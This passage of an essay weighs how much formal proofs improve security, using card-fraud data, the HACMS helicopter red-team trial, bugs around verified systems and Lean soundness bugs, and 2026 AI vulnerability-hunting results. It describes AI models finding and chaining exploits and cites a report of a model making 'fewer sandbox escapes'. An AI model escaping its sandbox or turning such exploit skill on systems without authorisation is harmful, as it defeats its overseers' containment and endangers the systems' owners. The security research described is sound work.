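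Symbolic Software suggests that Cryspen should have said it had "verified portions of our Rust code against certain properties", but adds that such wording doesn't sell. Cryspen's *libcrux* page has since moved closer to that wording, and states which properties the proofs cover for which groups of algorithms. Where a project puts its caveats probably matters as much as how complete they are. In 2018, seL4's explanation of its limits was among the first search results, but thousands of pages still paired the kernel with words like "unhackable". The short text that sellers and journalists copy, such as a package's one-line description, needs to include a caveat too.

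## What attackers did when one route was closed

If proving a component only moves risk elsewhere, attackers should soon switch to another route and take about as much as before. If it makes the whole system harder to attack, they should need more effort for the same reward, or give up. Nobody seems to have published a record of how attackers responded to a proven component in everyday use, but British banks have kept a similar record for payment cards.

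### Chip and PIN on British cards

In the mid-2000s, British banks issued cards with a chip, which is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, and had customers type a PIN instead of signing. Although this change didn't involve formal proofs, it closed one route across a whole country and left others open. That makes it a useful test of displacement, in which attackers move from a closed route to another route or target.

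Fraud in shops fell, according to Böhme and Moore. Losses on lost and stolen cards within Britain also fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals kept cloning British cards and used the copies at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. They also used stolen card details to buy things online, by phone or by post, which banks call card-not-present fraud. The banks had forecast some card-not-present losses, but the actual losses were much higher because the banks hadn't foreseen how quickly criminals would switch.

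Some routes to fraud bypassed the chip. A thief could shop online with only the card's number, or use a copied stripe at cash machines that still accepted one. Many banks later extended the chip's protection to online payments by handing out readers that check a PIN.

Böhme and Moore give the direction of these changes but not their size, so we can't tell from their account whether total losses rose or fell in the first few years. Figures for the past decade come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Losses are in millions of pounds, and the total includes some smaller categories.

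| | 2016 | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 36.9 | 16.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Lost and stolen cards | 96.3 | 95.1 | 104.0 | 109.8 |
| Card not present | 432.3 | 506.4 | 360.5 | 423.5 |
| All card fraud | 618.1 | 671.4 | 551.3 | 594.9 |
| Cases (millions) | 1.82 | 2.62 | 2.69 | 3.78 |
| Average loss per case (£) | 339 | 256 | 205 | 158 |

Losses from counterfeit cards fell by 87% between 2016 and 2025. UK Finance says the decline began in 2008 and credits the adoption of chip cards, first in Britain and then in other countries, which left criminals with fewer places to use a copied magnetic stripe.

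Total losses remained about £600 million a year, falling by only 4% over the same years, and card-not-present fraud made up about 70% of them at the start and end of the period. Card spending grew, however, and fraud as a share of it fell by about a third. Whether fraud only moved or also declined therefore depends on whether it is measured in pounds or as a share of spending.

### Whether moving cost the criminals anything

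Banks later also added checks to online payments, such as one-time passcodes sent to the customer. Card-not-present losses fell by 29% between 2018 and 2023, then rose by 17% over the next two years. Which?, the British consumer organisation, says the online checks "briefly deterred" card fraudsters. UK Finance reports that criminals now trick customers into revealing the passcodes.

That looks like another successful switch, but a less profitable one. Criminals took slightly less from 3.2 million card-not-present thefts in 2025 than from 1.4 million in 2016, as the average theft fell from £300 to £132. Banks also say they stopped 69p in every pound of attempted card fraud, up from 61p.

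So moving probably did cost the criminals something. The amount depends on whether they trick people with mass messages, which cost little more for each extra victim, or with individual phone calls.

Some criminals may also have moved from card fraud to other kinds of fraud. Between 2020 and 2025, losses from unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, fell by £80 million, while losses from authorised fraud, in which a criminal persuades the victim to make it, rose by £156 million. Within authorised fraud, scams that divert a payment meant for someone genuine fell from over half of losses to under a quarter. Banks can catch some of these by checking that the name on the account matches the intended recipient. The check is little help against scams in which the victim means to pay the criminal, for example for a fake investment. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025 to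 £437 million.

These figures don't track individual criminals, so they can't show that the people who gave up one fraud took up another. Investment scams can also take years to come to light, so some of the 2025 losses began earlier. Card-not-present fraud would probably have grown even without chip and PIN, because people started shopping online. Comparing countries that adopted chips in different years would help separate the effect of chips from that of online shopping.

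The card data fit the weakest-link view fairly well. Criminals quickly found the next route, and the total stolen is still large after two decades of new defenses. But closing routes seems to have achieved something, since each theft now brings in less than half of what it did in 2016.

### The HACMS aircraft before and after

HACMS, the US military research program that used seL4 to confine untrusted code, tried to put the proven component where attackers couldn't bypass it. Its researchers worked on a hobbyist quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA, which funded the program, hired a red team to attack both.

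In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report that the red team hijacked the original quadcopter's unencrypted communications and compromised the original helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory faults in third-party components. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account from the seL4 developers, says that in 2013 the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

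Each aircraft has two main computers. The mission computer communicates with the ground station and handles the camera, while the flight computer flies the aircraft. On the original helicopter, an attacker who got into the mission computer could easily reach the flight computer.

Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer in stages:

1. They moved the whole system, including its Linux operating system, into a virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer) running on seL4. This adds no security by itself, because an attacker who breaks in still finds everything in one compartment.
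2. They split the system into separate compartments and allowed only narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the most important parts in Ivory, a programming language that rules out most memory errors, and left the camera software on ordinary Linux in a compartment of its own.

The quadcopter had the same basic layout. One component decrypted and authenticated commands, and only that component could pass messages from outside to the flight computer. An attacker coming in through the radio or the camera therefore had to defeat that component or break the kernel's isolation.

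Less of this software had a proof than the publicity suggests. DARPA's case study, *HACMS*, says the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines "with formal methods", but not all of those lines were proven. Code written in Ivory resists crashes and memory corruption, but using the language doesn't prove that the code does the right thing. The proven kernel is only about 10,000 lines.

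Much of the helicopter's software remained unverified. Its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof. On top of that ran about 40,000 lines of flight software, only part of which the engineers rewrote. Cofer and colleagues considered VxWorks acceptable because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software had no proof either. The networking code was ordinary C, and the argument connecting the kernel's theorems to the safety of the whole aircraft remained informal.

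If the layout works, components such as VxWorks and the networking code don't need to be perfect. A bug in VxWorks is useful only to an attacker who can reach it. A bug in the networking code lets an attacker tamper with packets, but the packets are encrypted, so the attacker still can't forge a command.

### Six weeks, a free foothold and a flight

The red team then had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter but failed. It had the source code, compiled programs and design documents, so it didn't have to spend time working out how the system was built.

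Next, the organisers gave the red team full control of the camera's compartment, as if an attack on its Linux system had already succeeded. The attackers could do what they wanted with the camera software but couldn't get out of the compartment. This is the most informative part of the trial because it tests the kernel separately, whereas a failed attack from outside might only mean that the attackers never found a way into the camera.

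In February 2017, the team repeated the attack during a flight in Arizona with a person on board. They used rogue camera software to try to divert the helicopter into forbidden airspace. They also plugged in a USB device, as if during maintenance, with a virus meant to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. Neither attack achieved its goal, although some subsystems were compromised.

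An attack that had taken less than an hour now took more than six weeks, if it was possible at all. The red team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, calls the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". The team found no memory corruption or breach of isolation among the verified components it tested.

DARPA says the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's compartment. That is true only if the kernel's assumptions held. The theorem can't show whether those assumptions were hard to violate on this helicopter, but the red team's failure over six weeks is evidence that they were.

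The failed attempts to hack the drone at DEF CON in 2021 add little evidence, because neither Heiser nor DARPA says how many people tried, how long they had or what they were allowed to do.

### Routes outside the trial

The HACMS researchers left out some of the routes an attacker would be most likely to try next. Their requirements assume that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues accept that if an attacker takes over such a user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". They also excluded radio jamming and floods of messages, since nobody can stop an enemy from transmitting. The design assumes that the encryption is strong.

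These limits are sensible for a software project, but they keep attackers from choosing among all the possible routes, and that choice is central to the weakest-link view. A spy who finds the mission computer too hard to attack might bribe or trick someone at the ground station. The trial therefore shows that the software routes became much harder, but it doesn't show that the easiest way to take control of the helicopter did.

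Nearly everything public about the trial also comes from people with a stake in it. DARPA paid for the work, and the organisations that did it wrote the technical accounts. The red team acted as "friendly adversaries", reporting problems so that the builders could fix them before the next round. That is a good way to build a secure helicopter, but success after several rounds of repairs is weaker evidence of how well the approach would work the first time.

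The proof's contribution is even harder to isolate because the builders added encryption, authentication, separate compartments, a safer programming language and a proven kernel in the same program. Encryption alone would have stopped the hijacking of the quadcopter's open radio link. An unproven kernel with the same compartments might also have resisted attack for six weeks.

### Critical Linux flaws under a different design

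In *The Jury Is In* (2018), Biggs, Lee and Heiser offer a way to separate the effect of the layout from that of the proof. They examined all 115 Linux flaws listed as critical in a public vulnerability catalogue as of late 2017 and asked what effect each would have had under another design.

Linux has a monolithic kernel. Device drivers, file systems and network code all run inside it with full privileges, so a flaw in any of them can expose the whole system. A microkernel such as seL4 keeps only essential mechanisms in the kernel and runs other services as separate programs, each with the few privileges it needs.

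The comparison uses an imaginary operating system with all of Linux's features, built on seL4. An imaginary bug-free application runs on it and needs a network connection, stored files and a display. Two of the researchers independently judged how each flaw would affect this application, assuming the worst, and the third settled disagreements. They had enough information to classify 112 flaws.

| Effect of the new design | Flaws | Share |
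|---|---|---|
| Removed by the microkernel design alone | 33 | 29% |
| Removed if the microkernel is also verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but can still expose or alter data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

One flaw in the first group was in a driver for wireless USB devices. On Linux, a malicious packet could make the driver overwrite kernel memory and perhaps run the attacker's code with full privileges. On a microkernel, the attacker would control only the driver, which the application doesn't use.

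The second group contains mistakes in work that any kernel has to do itself. On some Nexus phones, for example, Linux mishandled a type of protected memory, which let a malicious app gain the kernel's privileges. A microkernel could have the same bug unless someone had proved it correct.

A proof wouldn't help with the five unaffected flaws. One was in a touchscreen driver that needed access to a shared connection inside the phone. An attacker could use that connection to replace the software that starts the phone and take control before the kernel began running.

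The layout removes 33 flaws and the proof removes 12, but the proof matters more than its count suggests because those 12 flaws are in the one part that every compartment depends on. Biggs and colleagues say that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical "with a microkernel-based design", a figure that includes these 12. If an unverified microkernel had all 12 bugs, 17 of the 112 flaws would still be critical instead of 5, and the 96% would drop to 85%. That difference is the most the proof could add, since a small kernel might have avoided some of the bugs anyway.

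How much the proof helps also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants only the application's data doesn't need a critical flaw, because the 43 partly reduced ones may be enough. Including those, up to 60 flaws remain useful on the unverified microkernel and up to 48 on the verified one. The proof removes 12 flaws for either goal, which is 71% of those that would still compromise the whole system but only 20% of those that could expose or alter the application's data.

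### A count of flaws without an attacker

All of these results are counterfactual, because nobody built or attacked the operating system in the study. Its new services would have their own bugs, and attackers would look for those instead of trying old Linux flaws.

Biggs and colleagues also assume an application that encrypts what it stores and sends, so it doesn't need to trust the file system or the network. They admit this is a best case and that most existing programs don't work this way. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, nearly as large as the 11% credited to verification. Heiser, one of the three judges, also helped create seL4.

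The percentages don't measure how much harder an attack becomes, either. Suppose each flaw takes an attacker the same effort to find and flaws turn up at random. Cutting the critical flaws from 112 to 5 would then mean that finding the first critical flaw takes about 22 times as much effort. With the 17 left by an unverified microkernel, it would take about 7 times as much. But an attacker who knows that the remaining weaknesses lie around the start-up software wouldn't search at random, so the gain would be smaller.

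### Testing placement and proof separately

The chip didn't protect online and foreign payments, and criminals moved to those. In the HACMS aircraft, attackers using the software routes had to get past the kernel to reach the controls, and the red team failed to do so. The common-step argument predicts both results. But the two cases also differ in who attacked, for how long and under what rules, and the red team wasn't free to try the routes where displacement would have appeared.

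A better trial would give independent attackers one of four versions of the same service, with or without a proven kernel and with or without a layout that makes the kernel a common step in attacks. The unproven kernel could be a version of seL4 from before its proof, with the 144 bugs that the proof uncovered. The two kernels would then be nearly the same in design and size, so most of the difference between them would be due to the proof.

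The attackers would need to be free to trick the administrator and break into the supplier, with the consent of the people involved. The organisers would pay only for the stolen key and record how long each team took, what it spent, and which routes it used or abandoned.

In the earlier route example, the proof raised the attacker's cost by $20,000 in the ordinary layout and by $100,000 in the redesigned one. A trial like this could show whether real attackers face a similar difference. If the proof raised their costs as little in the redesigned layout as in the ordinary one, that would count against the defense-in-depth view. If it raised their costs a lot in the ordinary layout, their next-cheapest route must have been more expensive than proponents of the weakest-link view usually assume.

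The trial would be expensive because attack times vary a lot between teams, so each version would need many teams. Some would run out of time without getting in. Their attack times would have to be recorded as longer than the trial, such as "more than six weeks", and not treated as proof that the system was secure.

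## Where faults in verified systems have turned up

Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence on how well proofs hold up comes from searches for faults in verified systems. So far, these searches have found almost no faults in proven code but many around it, and some of those involve assumptions that nobody had stated. This only partly supports the defenders of proofs, whose position implies that the remaining faults should be few and that each should involve an assumption somebody wrote down.

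### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when some crash or messages get lost. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service identical across servers. Chapar stores data under a weaker rule, that nobody should see an effect before its cause.

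The researchers read the code and specifications, then ran the systems while a fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted disk writes. They also checked each system for bugs they had found in the other two and for bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code between the proven part and the operating system or network | 11 | A server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
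| Specification | 2 | Nothing required a server to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang, a serious failure in systems meant to keep a service running. Most required a lost packet or a badly timed crash, but a client could trigger at least two with its own input, including one that let it inject extra commands into a single request.

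The specification bugs did no immediate damage. IronFleet's program carried out each request exactly once, although its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include exactly-once execution.

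Two of the tool bugs together made the build tool report that any program had passed, including programs that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's package contained incompatible files that made the prover crash, and the build tool didn't detect the crash. The core of the prover, which does the reasoning, wasn't at fault.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, although they looked specifically for them and spent more than eight months on the study. Protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the proofs covered them. For comparison, the researchers sampled 555 bugs that users and developers had reported in four unverified systems over one year. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one.

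The absence of protocol bugs among the 16 is moderate evidence that the proofs worked. Protocol bugs make up only 2% of the 555, and at that rate 16 bugs would include none about 70% of the time. But most of the 555 were in management tools and storage, which the prototypes largely lack. Among the communication, recovery, logging and protocol bugs alone, 12 of 58 (21%) concern the protocol, and at that rate 11 bugs would include no protocol bug about 8% of the time. The evidence is still limited because Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing bug counts between the two groups, and comparing proportions has some of the same problems.

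One would expect the proofs to work because a proven component can violate its intended behavior only if the programmer makes a mistake and a fault in the specification or the verifier hides that mistake, whereas in unproven code the programmer's mistake is enough.

One of the 11 interface bugs is hard to classify. When a Verdi server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the leading server ran out of stack memory (working space for function calls) and crashed. The overflow occurred in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from proven code. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the runtime because the proof didn't cover memory use, but a user might well call it a bug in the proven code.

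That crash also shows that not all the failed assumptions had been stated. Chapar's developers could reply that their guarantee explicitly depended on the network behaving as their model requires, but the limit on stack memory was implicit.

Fonseca and colleagues then built PK, a set of tests for the assumptions rather than the proven code. It runs the interface code separately to check whether it behaves as the proven code requires, and it disrupts the network and the disk. It also breaks programs on purpose to check whether verification detects the errors. PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but the team built it after finding them, so it would probably do worse on a system they hadn't studied.

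The study shows that a few hundred lines of ordinary code next to a proof deserve a lot of testing. It can't show that faults are concentrated at the interface, because it excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier. The researchers found no interface bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three systems.

### The CompCert compiler

An older study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), has a stronger result for proven code because its tests targeted that code. The researchers wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's version printed a different answer from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to the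 developers of 11 compilers.

CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its output behaves like its input. Testing with Csmith, which generates random C programs, found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong programs, all in the unproven front end, which reads the C code. One made a comparison come out false when it should have been true. Two more bugs came from the formal model of PowerPC processors, which didn't limit the size of a number that has to fit in 16 bits. The next tool in the chain rejected the oversized numbers, so these two didn't fail silently. The tests also caused a handful of crashes.

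Csmith was designed to test a compiler's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. It found bugs in those stages in every compiler tested except CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith couldn't find a wrong-code bug, after about six years of processor time.

This is better evidence than the absence of protocol bugs in the distributed systems, because the same tool found bugs in the same part of all the unproven compilers. It still covers only programs that Csmith could generate, which at that time had no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion.

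CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to some of the code that had contained them. Faults found outside the verified code can help developers decide what to verify next.

### 105 million runs against lean-zip

Lean is both a programming language and a tool for checking proofs, so people can write a program in it and prove theorems about that program. Ten AI agents used it to build the compression library lean-zip. The best-known theorem about lean-zip is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. A document dated 4 June features a version of this theorem (Lean, 2026).

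*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack the library in April 2026. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, since an agent that knew about the proofs might give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with several tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 files by hand, based on past flaws in another compression library.

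After 105.8 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It found two bugs elsewhere:

- The *Lean runtime* had a heap overflow, meaning that it could write past the end of a block of memory. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
- The *archive parser*, which has no theorems, trusted a size written in the file and asked for far more memory than the machine had. A small malicious file could therefore crash the program.

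A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News called it odd that the post's title suggests a defeat for verification, because the blogger had found no errors in the proven code. The commenter also pointed out that the runtime is separate from the part of Lean that checks proofs. The blogger reached a similar conclusion, and described finding no errors in the application code as the remarkable result.

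Both sides have a point, because one is judging the theorem and the other the whole program. The theorem still holds, but people who install a compression library also run the parser and the runtime, and a file from an untrusted source could crash the program. According to the blogger, Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, had presented lean-zip as verified end to end. The parser bug is a fair objection to that claim.

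But the clean result is weaker evidence for the proof than it looks, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any Lean program, with or without theorems. Even the unproven parser had no memory errors of its own. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the clean result to Lean's type system. The theorem is about files that lean-zip compressed itself, while an attacker would send a file that lean-zip never produced. So most of the 105.8 million runs tested Lean's protection against memory errors and did little to test the theorem.

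The runtime bug matters more than the parser bug in the long run because every Lean program depends on the runtime, while a developer can fix or prove a single parser. Lean has more than 250,000 installations. Two proven layers written in Lean would share the runtime's faults.

### False theorems that Lean accepted

A fault in the proof checker could be worse still, because the checker might accept a false theorem. This is called a soundness bug. If the checker accepts even one contradiction, any statement can be proved from it.

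On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance, exploited a missing check in Lean's proof checker. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says that Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug three days later. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report.

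Lean users can guard against such bugs by running a second, independently written checker, but a week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative, also accepted the false proof. The proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two checkers. De Moura is somewhat reassured that it needed two bugs and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. That is reasonable for accidental errors, which are unlikely to trigger both bugs at once. But someone who wants a false theorem accepted can look for a bug in each checker and write one proof that exploits both.

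More bugs followed. Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers fixed eight faults that they classed as soundness problems or that could lead to a false proof:

| Release | New faults fixed | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 1 | Needed malicious code running alongside the checker, where simpler ways to cheat already existed, according to Lean |
| 28 July | 1 | The Collatz bug, which also affected the recommended way of checking suspect proofs, according to Lean |
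| 10 August | 3 | One affected the recommended way of checking suspect proofs, according to Lean |
| 21 August | 3 | One false proof also passed nanoda, according to Lean |

One of the last three faults was in the runtime, which the Hacker News commenter correctly distinguished from the checker. But the official checker runs on the runtime, so on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, the fault could corrupt the checker's memory and make the checker accept a false theorem.

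These faults give little reason to doubt theorems that honest people have proved in Lean. According to the developers' notes for September, the last three require deliberately constructed input and matter for proofs from untrusted sources (Lean). Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the Collatz bug either. But the writer's honesty isn't supposed to matter once a checker has accepted a proof, and in the summer of 2026 it still did to some extent.

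Reviewers still caught Kumar's proof. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who examined it could see that it cheated, and so could Claude. The post describes a wager on whether a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year. It also reports that Kumar used the bug to help launch his company, which relies on Candle, a competing checker that is itself verified. Anyone could reproduce the finding, so his motive doesn't affect it.

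Lean isn't unusual in having such bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* says people have found them in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, which was used for seL4's proofs.

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published a false proof in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The proof relied on a function for cutting out part of a text. On extreme inputs, the function's logical definition and its compiled code gave different answers. Using both answers produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

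The firm stresses that this wasn't a fault in the proof checker. The problem arose only in proofs that use an option to run compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Lean lists the extra axiom when a user asks what a theorem depends on, so a reader could have seen this assumption and rejected the proof for relying on it.

The mismatch could also affect someone who never uses that option, because developers prove theorems about a function's logical definition, but users run the compiled code. A program that called this function on an extreme input could have returned the wrong text despite having a correct proof.

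### Specifications that allow wrong programs

Several people have re-examined verified code to check whether its specifications mean what their authors intended. For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year working on a C library from AWS that handles basic data structures. AWS had checked it with bounded model checking, which covers every execution up to a size limit and is therefore weaker than a full proof. The library had 169 small specifications for more than 20,000 lines of code. The researchers converted all 169 for one new tool and 153 for another.

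The researchers found no new bugs in the library, but they found several in the specifications. In one, a check applied only if a number was both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5, which is impossible, so the check never ran, perhaps for years. In another, a simplified stand-in for a function that removes an item from a table did not reduce the item count, and this hid a second mistake. After they reported the first errors, AWS reviewed its other specifications and fixed many similar errors.

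So the code was better than its specifications, as with IronFleet's requests and the specification errors in libcrux. An attacker gains nothing from such a fault until someone edits the code and introduces a bug that the specification should have ruled out. AWS reruns its checks on every change, but that won't catch the bug if the relevant check never runs.

*Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) describes an automated method for finding such gaps. The method makes small changes to the program and verifies each altered version. If a version still passes, the specification doesn't cover whatever the change affected. The project's ordinary tests then help to show whether the gap was deliberate. Ji confirmed 13 gaps in the Diem payment network and 21 in s2n, AWS's software for encrypted web connections. Diem's developers fixed all 13, and another three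 findings in Diem were harmless.

Each of these 34 blind spots is a place where a bug could go unnoticed, not evidence that one did. The method also finds only the gaps that its own kinds of change expose. It couldn't have found the load-exclusive channel in seL4, for example, because that fault came from something missing in the hardware model.

People who write proofs seem unsurprised by these results. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion of lean-zip, *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, said that the problems in their own proven code had mostly been subtle specification bugs.

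### The cases by location

The table puts the cases together. A dash means that the study didn't look there or gave no count.

| Case | Proven code | Unproven code around it | Specification, model or proof | Tools, runtime or checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | 0 | 6 | 2 | – |
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | 0, or 1 with the stack crash | 11, or 10 without it | 2 | 3 |
| AWS's C library, 2021 | 0 | – | Several | – |
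| Diem and s2n, 2023 | – | – | 34 blind spots | – |
| libcrux and hpke-rs, 2026 | 0 | 9 | 4 | – |
| lean-zip, 2026 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Lean, July to September 2026 | – | – | – | 9 |

Almost no faults turned up in proven code, across different kinds of software, proof tools and researchers. This supports the defense-in-depth view, which needs the proven layer to hold when attackers reach it. The faults found elsewhere give less support to the view that a proof leaves a short list of things to watch. They were in parsers, network code, processor models, build tools and the checker itself, and an owner would have had to watch all of these.

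Adding up the columns doesn't give a meaningful total, because a crash that an outsider can cause is much worse than a missing line in a specification. The columns also don't show which kind of fault is most common, because the studies looked for faults in different places. Specification faults dominate where researchers studied specifications, and checker faults appear where people tried to fool a checker.

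### What the counts leave out

All these counts start after a proof is finished, so they leave out much of the benefit of verification, because proving also exposes bugs. The seL4 proof exposed 144. Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports a similar effect in blockchain software, where AI models missed bugs in ordinary code review but found them when asked to construct proofs.

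Most of the systems have also seen little use. Fonseca and colleagues call the verified systems they studied research prototypes, while a great many users had tested the unverified systems in their comparison. Criminals had little reason to attack Chapar. Wide use of a product with the same proofs might reveal faults that eight months of research didn't. Publicity, on the other hand, makes faults seem more common, because a bug in a "proven" program gets a catchy headline and a long discussion, while few people write about a verified library in which they found nothing.

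The hardest problem is that there are seldom good line counts for working out bug rates. Fonseca and colleagues say that the interface parts are typically a few hundred lines long. If the three systems have 1,000 such lines between them, which is only a guess, they had 16 bugs per thousand lines. The seL4 kernel had about 18 per thousand before its proof (160 bugs in 8,700 lines). If the guess is right, the interface code is about as buggy as other unproven code, but there is much less of it.

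Search effort varies even more. Claude's 16 fuzzers spent about 300 hours on lean-zip in total, while CompCert withstood testing that used about 170 times as much processor time, though on older machines. If 105.8 million independent random runs reveal no fault, one can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 35 million would reveal one. But a fuzzer's runs aren't independent, and attackers don't choose their files at random. It would be more useful to know how many hours skilled people spent attacking the proven code and how many they spent on the code around it, but none of these studies gives both figures.

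## Whether faster, AI-assisted attackers cancel the gain

Every calculation so far has treated effort as a constraint on the attacker. In 2026, AI models began to do in hours what takes experts weeks, often for a few thousand dollars. This might make proofs pointless, because attackers will soon find another way in, or more valuable, because searching can't find bugs that a proof has ruled out. The answer depends mostly on whether AI can break a proof's assumptions as easily as it finds flaws in ordinary code.

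### What AI models found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At first, only selected companies and open-source developers could use it, through Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. The testers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it experiment. They ran many copies in parallel, each focused on a different file.

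A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings, along with a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed for years, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws.

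Turning a flaw into a working attack has also become easier. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws. When the testers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. In another test, it combined already patched Linux flaws into an attack that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine, which took under a day and cost under $2,000.

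Anthropic sells the model, and in April it couldn't describe most of the flaws because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. Results from AISLE, a security start-up, are easier to check. On 27 January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, published fixes for 12 vulnerabilities. AISLE says in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* that its AI system found all 12, and OpenSSL's chief technology officer confirmed that the company had reported them. One was high severity, one moderate and ten low, and three had been in the code since 1998–2000.

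Mythos had much less success with curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a May 2026 scan of 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of review, curl's security team concluded that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

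But other AI tools had already searched curl, and their reports had led to 200–300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. So curl is better evidence that searching can use up the flaws current tools can find than that AI search doesn't work. Stenberg doesn't think those flaws have run out, since new reports arrived while he was writing. And Mythos still found plenty of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, where the rate of new ones had once fallen for six years.

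Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) similarly distinguishes building exploits from finding flaws. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits (range 3 to 13 months). It is unclear how much better the model is at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for searching.

The searches have since grown much larger. Pplware's *Anthropic liberta o Claude Mythos após descobrir mais de 129 mil falhas* reports Anthropic's count of more than 129,000 flaws found by Project Glasswing between April and July. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, November 2026) reports the company's claim that a newer version is even better at finding flaws.

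Attacks have increased too, but much less than discoveries. According to Google data summarised in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed during the year. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

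Google's researchers suggest that most of this growth comes from flaws that were already public. Attackers may be using AI to work out what a patch fixes and attack machines that haven't installed it. If so, a proof has a benefit that the cost models leave out, because a component that needs fewer security patches gives attackers fewer clues.

### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect AI to weaken some defenses more than others. Protections that work by friction, making an attack tedious but not impossible, may lose much of their value because an AI model can get through tedious steps quickly. They expect "hard barriers" such as KASLR to hold up better. KASLR puts an operating-system kernel at a random place in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where to write.

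The Linux results partly support them. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them because other defenses blocked it. But from an ordinary user's account on the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

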